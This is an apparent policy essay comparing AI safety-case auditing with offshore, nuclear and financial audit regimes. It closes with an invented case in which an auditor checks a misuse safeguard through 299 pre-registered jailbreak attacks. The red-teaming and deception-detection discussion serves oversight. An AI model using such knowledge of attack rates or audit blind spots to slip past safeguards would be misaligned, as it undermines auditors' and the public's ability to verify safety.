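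The regulator's decision stays in force during the appeal, whereas an appeal suspends an ordinary British improvement notice. The stricter rule seems justified because an operator whose safety case has never satisfied the regulator hasn't yet shown that it should be operating. Private hearings would suit AI developers, who worry about revealing trade secrets, but the public would then need to see at least the decision and the reasons for it.

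### The interim acceptance of the UK EPR

Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), has been more willing than NOPSEMA to accept a design with work outstanding. In 2007 British regulators began assessing the UK EPR, a reactor that the French companies EDF and Areva wanted built in Britain. They used a voluntary process called Generic Design Assessment, which examines a reactor design before anyone builds it at a particular site.

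On 14 December 2011, ONR gave the UK EPR an interim acceptance with a list of 31 unresolved issues. EDF and Areva had to provide a resolution plan for each issue, listing the work and delivery dates, and ONR wanted credible plans before it granted the interim acceptance. It recorded less serious points as "assessment findings", which the future operator of a plant would deal with during detailed design, construction or commissioning. METR's severity grades make a similar distinction, but METR couldn't require Anthropic to produce a plan for the issues it considered significant.

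In 2009 the British, Finnish and French regulators jointly objected that the system for running the reactor and the system for protecting it in an emergency were too closely connected, so a fault might affect both. EDF and Areva agreed to add a backup safety system that doesn't rely on computers. When ONR granted interim acceptance, it still lacked enough design information about this backup, so the backup became one of the 31 issues. ONR accepted the promise of a repair at the interim stage, but EDF and Areva had to supply the design and supporting evidence to get final acceptance.

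Another issue required them to consider the lessons of the March 2011 Fukushima accident, which happened late in the assessment. A regulator can therefore add a new hazard to an issue list without restarting the assessment.

ONR granted final acceptance on 13 December 2012, after EDF and Areva had resolved all 31 issues. Until then, ONR would not allow safety-related construction of the nuclear island, meaning the reactor building and the neighbouring buildings that contain its safety systems. Some of the outstanding work could still have changed the design, and moving a wall or a cable route is expensive once the concrete has been poured. ONR would also have been under pressure to accept a weaker repair if the reactor had been half-built.

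The final acceptance covered only a generic design. To build a power station, EDF also needed a site licence and ONR's consent for important stages of construction. ONR licensed the Hinkley Point C site in November 2012, a few weeks before it accepted the reactor design. The licence showed that ONR considered the operator and the site suitable, but EDF still needed an accepted design before it could build the reactor.

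ONR gave a second reactor, Westinghouse's AP1000, an interim acceptance on the same day in 2011, with 51 unresolved issues. Westinghouse then paused the process and did not get final acceptance until March 2017. The issues stayed open for more than five years, but no AP1000 was operating in Britain during that time. An interim acceptance is much riskier when the product is already in use, because the company can benefit from the acceptance without ever resolving the issues.

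### The Nimrod Review and paper safety

A safety case can also go wrong because the people writing it care more about getting it accepted than about finding hazards. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had prepared the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2005.

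*The Nimrod Review* (2009) concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. The people who worked on the actual safety case assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for about 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork to document that belief.

Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards in the Nimrod safety case open and about 30% unclassified, but gave its customer the impression that the work was finished. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the work without having read BAE's reports. The Nimrod team missed the danger despite having a safety case, a hazard log and an outside adviser. Recording a hazard as open is useful only if someone reads the record and insists on an answer.

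Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand, and to have the people who operate the equipment do more of the work on them. He also suggested calling them "risk cases", which might discourage authors from assuming that the equipment is safe.

Defenders of the offshore system could add that the Nimrod safety case had no outside regulator, since the Ministry of Defence both operated the aircraft and approved the case. NOPSEMA is separate from the companies it regulates, requires them to involve their workforce in preparing the safety case, and always checks the core of the hazard assessment in detail. Under both the Australian and British systems, the operator remains responsible for safety after the safety case is accepted.

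This is a good reply to the claim that safety cases are bound to fail, but companies still have an incentive to write for the assessor, and if anything it is stronger when they can't earn money without an acceptance. NOPSEMA also generally assumes that the information an operator submits is correct. Beyond the core requirements, it usually examines three or more selected topics in detail. A polished but false statement about any other topic could go undetected. The regulator must inspect the real facility to find such a statement, and an AI auditor would likewise need to look at the running system and its logs.

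### What transfers to AI

Gas leaks, fires and blocked escape routes have happened many times on offshore platforms, so an assessor can notice when an operator has left one out. AI has no comparable history of catastrophic accidents. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case had to model the system and work out the routes to harm themselves. An AI auditor can still refuse to start a review without a hazard list, but a list that looks complete would be weaker evidence than it is offshore.

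The timetables transfer less well to AI. A platform may operate for decades, so a year of assessment is a small part of its life. Anthropic already had a more capable model than Opus 4.6 when METR finished its second review. If an AI audit took 360 days, as an offshore assessment with a resubmission can, the developer might have replaced the system before the verdict. A shorter deadline would help, as would reviewing a revision instead of the whole case. But a new model can differ from its predecessor in ways the developer didn't intend, so an auditor couldn't assume that only the planned changes mattered.

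Partial acceptance transfers better, because AI development also has stages. An auditor could accept a safety case for training a model but reject it for internal use, or accept it for internal use but reject it for release. The rule that the old safety case stays in force would also work for many refusals, because customers could keep using the previous model while the developer repaired the case for the next one. However, a partly trained model may already be able to write code or attack a computer, whereas a platform can't produce oil during construction. The stages would need to start early enough to cover that risk, and the developer would have to prevent staff from using the model for anything the auditor hasn't yet accepted.

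An issue list like ONR's could work without a new law if the developer agreed to it by contract. The auditor would list the defects, the developer would write a plan to resolve each one, and neither side could call the interim verdict an approval. But the UK EPR's designers worked through their list knowing that nobody could build the reactor in Britain until they finished. An AI developer that could release its model after the interim verdict would have far less reason to carry out its plans.

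The lack of a licence also affects how willing an auditor should be to accept a safety case with conditions. NOPSEMA can prefer rejection because a rejected operator has to come back with a better case. If an AI auditor without the power to require this rejects a case outright, the developer may release the model anyway and ignore the defects. If the developer wants the auditor's public confirmation, the auditor might achieve more by accepting the case conditionally and setting a date when the confirmation lapses unless the developer has fixed the defects.

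## How financial auditing handles a failed opinion

A financial auditor has less formal power than NOPSEMA or ONR. Like most AI auditors, it is a private firm paid by its client, and it can't shut the client down. But a bad opinion has consequences under American securities law and with investors, so a listed company usually tries to settle the auditor's objections before the auditor signs.

### Qualified opinions, adverse opinions and disclaimers

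A company's management prepares its accounts, and the auditor gives an opinion on whether the accounts present the company's finances fairly under accepted accounting rules. A clean opinion means they do, in all material respects. An error is material if it would matter to an investor.

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to oversee the auditors of listed companies. The PCAOB's *AS 3105* describes three alternatives to a clean opinion and gives sample reports for them.

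| Opinion | What it means | Example from the model reports |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | The accounts are fair except for a stated matter | The company left certain lease obligations out of its property and debt |
| Adverse | The accounts as a whole are not fair | The company valued its property by appraisal and ignored taxes that it would owe later |
| Disclaimer | The auditor gives no opinion | The company didn't count its stock and no longer had evidence of what its older property had cost |

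The choice between a qualified and an adverse opinion depends on how large the error is and how much of the accounts it affects. If the accounts omit a lease, a reader can allow for the error as long as the auditor states its size. Recording assets at appraisal values is harder to allow for because it also distorts depreciation, inventory values and reported profit.

Missing evidence can lead to either a qualified opinion or a disclaimer. If the client has significantly restricted the audit, the auditor should ordinarily issue a disclaimer. So if Apollo's account of its dispute with OpenAI is right, a financial auditor in the same position would probably have to disclaim an opinion.

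The PCAOB treats an uncertain future differently from withheld evidence. When the outcome of a pending lawsuit is unknowable, the auditor can still give a clean opinion if the available evidence supports management's analysis and the accounts disclose the uncertainty properly. This rule doesn't transfer well to AI. An investor who knows about a lawsuit can pay less for the shares, but disclosing that nobody knows how a model will behave doesn't make the model safer.

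Two other rules would be more useful to an AI auditor. An auditor who believes that the accounts are materially wrong may not disclaim an opinion, so it cannot soften "false" into "unable to conclude". An auditor who gives an adverse opinion or a disclaimer also may not endorse individual items in the accounts, because readers might pay more attention to the endorsements. A developer whose safety case has failed could similarly advertise the two or three claims that its auditor accepted. But a complete ban on endorsing individual claims would go too far for AI, because the developer needs to know which claims the auditor accepted in order to plan a limited repair.

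### Who corrects the accounts

Suppose an auditor finds that a company has valued its inventory at $10 million when it can sell it for only $6 million. The auditor can propose a $4 million write-down but can't enter it in the accounts, which remain management's responsibility. Under AS 2810, one of the PCAOB's *Auditing Standards*, the auditor must promptly tell management about the errors it finds so that management can correct them, and must then check the corrections. If management refuses to correct a material error, the auditor must give a qualified or adverse opinion.

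Management rarely wants a failed opinion, because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, generally does not accept a listed company's annual accounts if the auditor has given a qualified or adverse opinion or declined to give one. The company has to correct any error the auditor finds or persuade the auditor that it isn't material. Much of this argument takes place in private, and investors may see only the corrected accounts.

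A company can also restate old accounts after an unfavorable opinion. The auditor may then give a clean opinion on the restated version, but it must disclose the date and type of its earlier opinion and explain why the opinion changed. METR kept a similar record by publishing both versions of its review.

### Re-examining a single weakness under AS 6115

Auditors of many listed companies also give an opinion on internal control over financial reporting, the checks that keep the accounts accurate. One such check is comparing the cash in the company's books with its bank statements. A material weakness is a flaw in these checks that leaves a reasonable possibility of a material error going unnoticed. A single material weakness is enough for an adverse opinion on the controls, even if the accounts are accurate.

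The SEC accepts accounts with this kind of adverse opinion, so the company can carry on as usual. But even if it fixes the weakness in April, the adverse opinion stands until the next annual audit. The PCAOB adopted *Auditing Standard No. 4* in 2005, explaining that it wanted to give companies a timely way to remove the "stain". The SEC approved the standard, now called AS 6115, in February 2006.

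Under the PCAOB's *AS 6115*, the auditor gives an opinion only on whether a previously reported material weakness still exists on a date that management chooses. The auditor can do this only if management:

- accepts responsibility for the company's controls;
- evaluates the controls that it believes fix the weakness, using the same criteria as in its last annual assessment;
- asserts that those controls are effective;
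- supports the assertion with sufficient evidence, including documentation; and
- presents a written report to accompany the auditor's.

Management must also state a control objective, a target that, if met, means the weakness is gone. In one PCAOB example, a company failed to reconcile its bank accounts at 50 subsidiaries. It would have to show that its staff now prepare complete and accurate reconciliations on time.

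The auditor needs evidence that the controls are well designed and that they work in practice. A new procedure manual isn't enough if nobody has followed it yet. The auditor can test a daily control on almost any date, but may have to wait until the end of a quarter to test one that operates only when the company closes its books. Sometimes the auditor must also check the figures. If the weakness affected the company's estimate of unpaid bills, for instance, the auditor would ordinarily test that estimate.

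The PCAOB requires the auditor to test every control needed to meet the objective, including those that worked before, because they may have stopped working since the last audit. If an objective depends on four controls and one failed, the auditor must test all four again. An AI developer that repaired a faulty monitor would likewise have to show that the monitor works, that its logs are complete, that staff read the alerts and that somebody can stop the model.

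The auditor still doesn't have to audit all the controls again, because it already knows the company from its annual audit and its opinion is very narrow. It has to update only the knowledge relevant to the weakness. The report must state that the auditor has not audited the company's controls as a whole, and it must mention any other reported weaknesses that it doesn't cover. A new auditor can do the work, but it first has to study the relevant controls and ask the previous auditor why it reported the weakness.

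The auditor can also rely partly on tests by the company's own staff. In the example with 50 subsidiaries, the auditor might test the central controls and a few locations itself, check other people's tests at a few more, and review the results from the rest. If the company had only one bank account, the auditor would have to do nearly all the work itself.

Some weaknesses are unsuitable for this procedure. If senior managers routinely ignore the controls, the problem affects so many objectives that management and the auditor may be unable to list them all. They should leave such a weakness to the annual audit. The procedure also excludes weaknesses that emerged after the last audit, because they may be signs of a wider change in the company.

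The PCAOB also considered cases where a weakness stops being material even though the company's controls haven't improved. For example, a company might buy another business and grow so much that an error that was once material no longer is. The PCAOB advises caution in such cases and expects many of them to need a full audit. An AI auditor should be equally wary of a developer that resolves an objection by raising its threshold for severe harm.

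The auditor can conclude that the weakness still exists or that it no longer does, but can't give a qualified opinion. If anything limits the auditor's work, the auditor must disclaim an opinion or withdraw from the engagement. The PCAOB originally proposed that auditors write that the company had "eliminated" the weakness, but changed this to "no longer exists" after commenters objected that readers might think no lesser faults remained.

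If the repair has failed, the auditor does not have to publish a report, but it must tell the company's audit committee in writing. Investors may therefore never learn of the failed attempt. The auditor must still consider its conclusion when it reviews the company's quarterly disclosures to investors about its controls.

There seems to be no public count of how often companies use AS 6115, but it was not meant to be routine. According to Accounting Today's *PCAOB releases internal controls standard*, board member Daniel Goelzer called the proposal a "narrowly drawn tool" and hoped companies would use it sparingly. The procedure is voluntary, and CFO, a magazine for finance executives, noted that companies already must report gaps in their controls in quarterly and annual filings. A company can announce its own repair now and get an auditor's opinion at the end of the year, so it has little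 reason to pay for an extra opinion unless investors are worried enough to want one sooner. Both companies that commented on the draft feared they might come under pressure to buy these opinions.

In most places, AI developers have no annual audit to wait for, so a limited re-review could be more valuable to them. But it would be harder to do well, because the auditor may never have examined the whole system.

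### The audit committee and Section 10A

An American listed company must have an audit committee, a group of independent directors who appoint the auditor, set its pay and oversee its work. It is also responsible for resolving disagreements between management and the auditor about financial reporting. An auditor who can't persuade the finance director can therefore appeal to that person's superiors. OpenAI's reported agreements with its assessors contain no equivalent.

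Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act also provides a way for a case to reach the regulator when an auditor finds signs of an illegal act, such as bribes recorded as consulting fees.

1. The auditor works out whether an illegal act is likely to have occurred and how it would affect the accounts. Unless the matter is clearly inconsequential, it informs management and makes sure that the audit committee knows.
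2. If the act has a material effect on the accounts, management fails to take timely and appropriate action, and the auditor expects to resign or depart from its standard opinion as a result, it reports its conclusions directly to the board.
3. The board has one business day to notify the SEC and give the auditor a copy of the notice.
4. If the copy doesn't arrive in time, the auditor must resign or send its own report to the SEC within one more business day. Even if it resigns, it must send the report.

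Investors can't sue the auditor over what it writes in that report. The earlier steps give the company a chance to deal with the problem internally, and the deadlines prevent the board from hiding it.

Section 10A covers illegal acts, not ordinary accounting disputes. This would be a serious limitation in AI, where a developer can have a very weak safety case without breaking any law. A similar rule for AI auditors would need a different trigger, such as an unresolved critical finding about a model already in use.

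### What a company must disclose when it changes auditor

A listed company that changes auditor must report this to the SEC on a public Form 8-K within four business days. Item 304 of Regulation S-K requires the company to state whether the old auditor resigned or was dismissed, whether that auditor gave an adverse opinion, a qualified opinion or a disclaimer in the past two years, and whether the audit committee recommended or approved the change.

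The company must also describe any disagreement with the old auditor over accounting, disclosure or the scope of the audit that would have affected the opinion if left unresolved, even if they did resolve it. The company then has to ask the old auditor for a letter stating whether it agrees with this account, and file the letter publicly. If the company leaves out an argument about its debts, for example, the auditor can say so in the letter.

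These rules make dismissing an auditor more costly. *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees* (Lennox, 2002) cites earlier research in which share prices fell significantly when companies disclosed a disagreement with the auditor they were replacing. Managers who own shares then lose money. The Illinois audit law has no comparable rule.

### Evidence on opinion shopping

Opinion shopping means looking for an auditor who will give a more favourable opinion. Early American studies compared the old auditor's last opinion with the new auditor's first. They found that new auditors were generally no more favourable, and concluded that shopping didn't work.

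Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, used a better comparison. He studied British companies that changed auditor and companies that didn't, and estimated what opinion each would have received if it had made the opposite choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of 100 troubled companies got an unfavourable opinion last year, all 100 then changed auditor, and 60 got one this year. If the companies' finances have got worse and their old auditors would have given 80 unfavourable opinions this year, changing auditor reduced the number of unfavourable opinions by 20, even though the total is the same as last year. Using this method, Lennox found that opinion shopping was a highly significant predictor of auditor changes in Britain.

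Lennox then applied the method to American companies from 1996 to 1998, using 19,273 yearly observations, according to a review of *Opinion Shopping and the Role of Audit Committees when Audit Firms are Dismissed*. He estimated that opinion shopping motivated 17% of auditor dismissals, even though the stricter American disclosure rules might have been expected to deter it. These dismissals came later in the reporting period than others, which may have left the new auditor less time to find problems.

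Audit committees were more likely to disapprove of dismissing an auditor when the company was shopping for a more favorable opinion. But independent members were also more likely to leave committees that disapproved, either because managers pushed them out or because they didn't want to be associated with the dismissal. In both cases, the company lost the directors most likely to object next time.

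A larger study by Jong-Hag Choi and three colleagues examined going-concern opinions, in which an auditor expresses substantial doubt that a company can stay in business. It used 11,628 yearly observations of about 3,560 distressed American companies over nine years. According to the American Accounting Association's *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* (2019), the researchers classified 57% of the companies as opinion shoppers. Of the shoppers, 16% received a going-concern opinion, compared with 28% of the other companies. Among 142 companies that went bankrupt, 45% of the shoppers had previously received a clean opinion, compared with 19% of the rest.

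The 57% figure probably overstates deliberate shopping. Choi and his colleagues counted a company as a shopper if its decision to keep or replace its auditor matched the choice their model predicted would help it avoid a going-concern opinion. A company that kept its auditor out of habit could therefore count as a shopper. The bankruptcy figures are more worrying, because they suggest that shoppers' investors got fewer warnings. Shoppers that changed auditor also misstated their accounts more often, while those that kept their auditor were no more likely to restate their accounts than companies that didn't shop. The researchers suggest this is because a new auditor has to recover its start-up costs and is more afraid of losing the client.

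Other studies have used Lennox's method to look at different opinions and different kinds of switch:

- Newton, Persellin and colleagues (2016), in *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition*, found that American companies successfully shopped for clean opinions on their internal controls, mainly where auditors competed heavily for clients.
- *Do Audit Clients Successfully Engage in Opinion Shopping?* examined changes of the individual partner in charge of an audit in China. Companies that shopped successfully in this way had lower-quality earnings figures, and the new partners were more inclined to give clean opinions than the old ones.
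- Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues (2022), in *Opinion-shopping*, found successful shopping between audit firms in Spain but none between partners.
- *Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches* (2019) found that American companies avoided going-concern opinions between 2000 and 2017 by moving to another office of the same audit firm. This was more common among companies with a low risk of bankruptcy, and they tended to choose offices that gave few false warnings, so the switches did not look opportunistic.

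As the last study shows, a company may have a good reason to want a second opinion. An AI developer might also replace an auditor because the auditor had misunderstood its system. The disclosure rules handle this fairly well because they allow the change and let both sides explain themselves.

Forcing companies to change auditors regularly is a less attractive solution. *Bankruptcy, Auditor Switching and Audit Failure* (Lennox, 1998) found that new auditors in Britain gave less accurate warnings of bankruptcy because they knew less about their clients. A new auditor of an AI developer would probably have the same problem, perhaps to a greater degree, because much of what the auditor needs to know isn't in any public document.

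### How the PCAOB inspects auditors

Before the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) existed, American accounting firms reviewed one another. Critics argued that these reviews lacked credibility, and independent PCAOB inspections replaced them (Hilary and Lennox, 2005, *The credibility of self-regulation*). The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the PCAOB, requires it to inspect a firm every year if the firm audits more than 100 listed companies, and at least every three years if it audits 100 or fewer.

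Inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) select some of an audit firm's audits and check whether the firm gathered enough evidence for its opinions. They also assess the firm's quality controls, such as how it trains and supervises staff. The PCAOB publishes the faults it finds in individual audits without naming the clients. It publishes its criticisms of the firm's quality controls only if the firm hasn't dealt with them satisfactorily within 12 months. For serious violations, it can also fine the firm or revoke its registration, which bars the firm from auditing listed companies.

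The threat of publication gives a firm a reason to fix its quality controls quickly. But its clients and their investors may rely on the firm for a year without knowing about the problem. An AI developer could release several models in that time.

An inspector's criticism means that the auditor did too little to support its opinion. The client's accounts may still be correct. Under another standard, AS 2901, an auditor who discovers that it left out a necessary procedure may have to go back and perform it, which is much less work than a new audit.

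It is unclear how much the inspections have reduced opinion shopping. Choi and his colleagues found that it declined sharply from 2004 to 2006, soon after the PCAOB began work, but returned to its earlier level. Inspectors can catch an auditor who does poor work, but may find it harder to prove that an auditor favored the client on a close call.

### What AI auditing lacks

Proposals such as the "auditor of auditors" would give AI something like the PCAOB, but the PCAOB inspects audit firms against detailed standards that don't yet exist for AI. A financial auditor who objects that a lease is missing from the accounts can point to the accounting rule that requires the company to include it. METR and Anthropic had no rule to settle whether full automation of research was the right threshold for danger, or how many employees a survey needed to include. Without agreed standards, a developer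 can more easily present an auditor's refusal to approve its safety case as one expert's opinion and look for another expert.

AI auditing also lacks readers with a strong personal reason to care about the result. Shareholders react to an adverse opinion because their money is at stake, and a company that can't reassure them may struggle to raise more. An AI developer's investors, like the customers Scholl describes, would bear little of the harm from a catastrophe. They might worry about lawsuits or a ban, but they might also lose money if a refusal delayed a profitable model, so they can't be relied on to punish a developer for a weak safety case.

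Another advantage of financial auditing is that its mistakes often come to light. When companies go bankrupt or restate their accounts, researchers can check what the auditor wrote beforehand. Choi and his colleagues had 142 bankruptcies to examine. AI has had very few comparable failures, so an auditor could approve weak safety cases for years before anyone had evidence that it was too lenient.

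## Choosing a remedy and the powers it requires

AI auditing lacks the detailed standards and worried shareholders that give financial auditors influence, so AI auditors need another source of it. The table compares existing and proposed arrangements on the five factors that determine how much an auditor can accomplish by refusing to approve a safety case.

| Arrangement | Who may refuse? | What stops meanwhile? | Who chooses the fix? | Who checks the fix? | Who hears a dispute? |
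|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's reviews of Anthropic | METR, by invitation | Nothing | Anthropic | METR, if the revised text affects its opinion | Nobody outside Anthropic |
| Review of DeepMind's safety case | Six outside reviewers | Nothing | DeepMind | Nobody | Nobody |
| Apollo's work at OpenAI | Apollo, within the agreed scope | Nothing | OpenAI | No reported provision | No reported provision |
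| Comprehension audits (proposal) | The auditors | Release and internal use of dependent systems | An executive, who must make the repairs the auditors require | The auditors | An audit review board |
| Illinois audit law | An auditor the developer hires | Nothing | The developer, if it wants to fix anything | Nobody | Nobody |
| EU certificates | A notified body | Sale of the system | The provider, though bad training data means retraining | A notified body | The AI Act doesn't say |
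| EU rules for general-purpose models | The European Commission | Whatever the Commission restricts | The developer can offer commitments; the Commission can request measures | The Commission | The Court of Justice |
| British offshore platforms | The regulator | Operation | The operator, unless the regulator directs a revision | The regulator | Someone the minister appoints |
| American company accounts | The company's auditor | Nothing directly, but the SEC generally won't accept the accounts | Management | The auditor | The audit committee |

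In nearly every row of the table, the company chooses the fix, even on an oil platform that a regulator can shut down. The arrangements differ more in which operations stop and who checks the fix.

A company needs a notified body's approval to sell a product and a financial auditor's approval to file acceptable accounts, so neither ever has to order the company to stop. An AI auditor could have the same influence if a law, a contract or a large customer made its confirmation a condition of something the developer wanted.

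### Matching the remedy to the defect

The auditor can state what kind of defect it found and which claims the defect affects, so that the developer does not try to fix every defect by editing the safety case.

| Defect | Usual remedy | What should stop meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| The safety case misstates evidence that is otherwise sound | Correct the text | Nothing |
| The evidence exists, but the auditor hasn't seen it | Hand it over by a deadline | Decisions that depend on the claim |
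| The evidence doesn't exist yet | Run new tests or narrow the claim | Uses that the existing evidence doesn't cover |
| The evidence supports only a narrower claim | Narrow the claim and the permitted use together | Uses outside the narrower claim |
| A safeguard doesn't work | Repair it, then attack the repaired version | Uses that depend on the safeguard |
| Both sides accept the facts but disagree about what they mean | Appeal | Whatever the refusal had already stopped |
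| No available test can settle the claim | Restrict the system while researchers develop a test | Uses that would be unacceptable if the claim were false |

The right-hand column also depends on how much harm a false claim could cause. Missing evidence about whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon justifies a much wider hold than missing evidence about whether it is rude to customers.

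Sometimes a developer has the evidence but nobody there can explain it. In a comprehension audit, Bodkin and colleagues would give a conditional pass to a team that can't answer many questions about its results because the main contributors have left. A safety case needs a stricter rule. If the top-level claim depends on a test that nobody at the company can explain, the developer should run the test again.

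### When the whole audit has to be repeated

In a limited re-review, the auditor relies on the parts of the first audit that it isn't redoing. In four situations, it can't rely on them.

If the developer falsified evidence, the auditor has no reason to believe it was the only false record. Auditors work largely from samples, and once someone has tampered with the records, a clean sample is weak evidence that the rest are accurate. An honest mistake doesn't raise the same doubt. For example, Anthropic's miscounted survey answer needed only a correction rather than a new audit.

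If the system has changed materially, the old results describe a different system. A new base model would normally require a full repeat of the audit, while a change to one filter might not. But Brundage and colleagues warn that a change as small as enabling a new tool or relaxing a filter threshold can materially affect how easily people can misuse a system, and they acknowledge that experts don't agree on how large a change should trigger a new certification. The auditor can avoid some of this disagreement by listing in its first report the model version, safety settings and kind of deployment its conclusion covers.

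If a premise that the whole argument depends on fails, as DeepMind's premise about stealth did, the auditor has to reassess what every test result shows.

If the auditor was compromised, the developer needs a new auditor. The lead auditor might, for example, have owned shares in the developer, or in a competitor that would benefit from a refusal. Brundage and colleagues propose barring lead auditors from holding direct equity in a company they audit and requiring everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. The new auditor could reuse logs and recordings from the first audit, but not the first auditor's judgements.

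A repeat audit is of little use if the new auditor has to take the same things on trust. Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much an auditor must take on trust. Their cost estimates are rough.

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What the auditor still assumes | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several model versions and some private documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents | Most of what the company says is true | $300,000–600,000 |
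| AAL-2, moderate | Months or more; some access to model internals, logs, full safety cases and staff | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | The samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving it | About $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
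| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Nobody has a completely new way to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

If an auditor has caught a developer falsifying results, another AAL-1 audit would be almost worthless. AAL-3 would be much more suitable, but in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues considered it very difficult at best, and AAL-4 infeasible. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. For now, the auditor would have to collect the most important evidence itself and admit that it can't rule out further deception.

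The auditor's level of access matters more for lifting a refusal than for issuing one. One working attack is enough to reject a safeguard, and the auditor may be able to find it with only ordinary access to the model. To confirm a repair, the auditor also needs to know that the company has installed it in every version people use.

### An invented refusal after 40 failed attacks

Suppose a developer claims that attacks on its model's misuse safeguards succeed less than 1% of the time. Its evidence is 40 independent attacks, all of which failed. The auditor declines to confirm the claim.

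If each attack succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that 40 in a row fail is (1 − p)⁴⁰. At a success rate of 2%, twice the developer's limit, all 40 would still fail about 45% of the time. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)⁴⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 0.072

The evidence is therefore compatible with a success rate of up to about 7%. To bring the upper bound down to 1%, the developer needs *n* attacks without a success, where:

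0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

That means 299 attacks, or about 300. If one attack got through, the developer would need 473 in total to support the same claim.

The auditor has found the claim unproven, not false. An appeal would be pointless because nobody disputes the arithmetic. The developer could narrow its claim to "less than 8%", but this would hardly justify a public release, because at a 7% success rate, someone who made ten independent attempts would have about a 52% chance of succeeding at least once. The auditor instead accepts a restricted release to a few vetted companies, whose staff log in under their own names. The developer can then block an account after one suspicious request, which limits how many attempts anyone gets.

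Before the new tests begin, the two sides agree on 299 fresh attacks, the methods the testers will use and what counts as a success. Brundage and colleagues recommend this kind of pre-registration because it stops people from adjusting the standard after seeing the results. The plan is risky for the developer because, even if the true success rate were 0.5%, well below the limit, there would be only about a 22% chance that all 299 attacks would fail. A developer that expects an occasional attack to succeed should agree to a larger test from the start.

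On attack 212, the model gives a tester instructions that the auditor thinks it should have refused to give. The developer appeals, arguing that the instructions are in any textbook. The restrictions stay in force while two specialists, employed by neither side, compare the answer with the agreed definition. They uphold the auditor's decision. If they had sided with the developer, the testers could have continued with the remaining 87 attacks.

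The developer repairs its filter. The first 212 attacks tested the old filter, so the count restarts at zero, and this time all 299 attacks fail. The auditor then does a limited re-review. It checks the results and the repair, confirms that the new filter is in the version the developer plans to release, and reconsiders the claims that depend on it. It also reruns some of the attacks. The Frontier Model Forum says that assessors who replicate tests usually concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. The upper bound here is almost exactly 1%, which is close to the threshold. The auditor confirms the claim and lifts the restrictions.

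The calculation makes the strong assumptions that the attacks are independent, that each has the same chance of success and that they resemble what real attackers will try. If the 299 attacks were variations on ten techniques, and all the variations on a technique succeeded or failed together, the auditor would have only ten independent results, and the upper bound would be about 26%.

Real attackers also learn from their failures and share what works. If one of them finds a universal jailbreak like the one in GPT-5.5, a low success rate in earlier tests will provide little assurance. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, warn that assurance from tests of a model degrades rapidly as jailbreaks evolve. The confirmed claim should therefore state the attack methods, the model version and the test dates. The auditor should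 also ask experts to attack the safeguards however they like, because a fixed list includes only methods that somebody has already thought of.

### The powers an auditor needs

The developer in this example cooperated throughout. An auditor can't count on that, so it needs some powers in writing. Brundage and colleagues discuss many of them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) does too, although it covers voluntary reviews of whether a company follows its own framework, not whether its models are safe.

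The auditor first needs the power to obtain evidence. Brundage and colleagues want access to include model internals, decision records and staff interviews where the audit requires it, with quick independent mediation of disputes about scope. If a company refuses access without adequate justification, they would have the auditor draw an adverse inference, which is a useful power because the auditor can exercise it without a court. Homewood and colleagues list sources ranging from organisation charts to model weights, but they let the company exempt those it considers too sensitive or costly to share. They have some reason for caution, since they describe a case in which an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a weakness during a security review and later exploited it to reach Capital One's banking data.

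The auditor should also be able to require the developer to answer each finding. Brundage and colleagues give the company a right to respond to a draft and would include its response in the final record where appropriate. Homewood and colleagues suggest that a company could publish its planned follow-up actions. Neither group proposes requiring the company to answer every finding by a deadline. A contract could require the developer to say within two weeks whether it will fix the defect, dispute it or accept the risk, and why.

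The two proposals complement each other on the power to trigger a hold. Homewood and colleagues describe three possible responses to a failed review: delay nothing, delay certain actions until the company complies in key areas, or delay them until it complies in all areas. The company would decide beforehand which actions to delay, but it could escape the hold by disagreeing with the findings. They also warn that a company in a hurry to resume may settle for an inadequate fix. Even their "comprehensive" approach requires compliance only in key areas.

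Brundage and colleagues would have a certification lapse or drop to a lower level when its assumptions fail, whether or not the company agrees, but they don't propose letting auditors stop a release. A developer could combine the two ideas by committing to a hold that begins when the auditor's confirmation lapses or the auditor records a critical finding.

An auditor may need to require a new assessment after a serious incident or a major change to the system. Brundage and colleagues discuss reviews after such events and also want companies to warn auditors about upcoming changes. Homewood and colleagues discuss these reviews too, and suggest annual reviews for companies that want more than the minimum. Neither group explains how an auditor could insist on a review that the company didn't want. The simplest solution is to give every confirmation an expiry date, so that a developer who refuses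 a new assessment loses the old confirmation.

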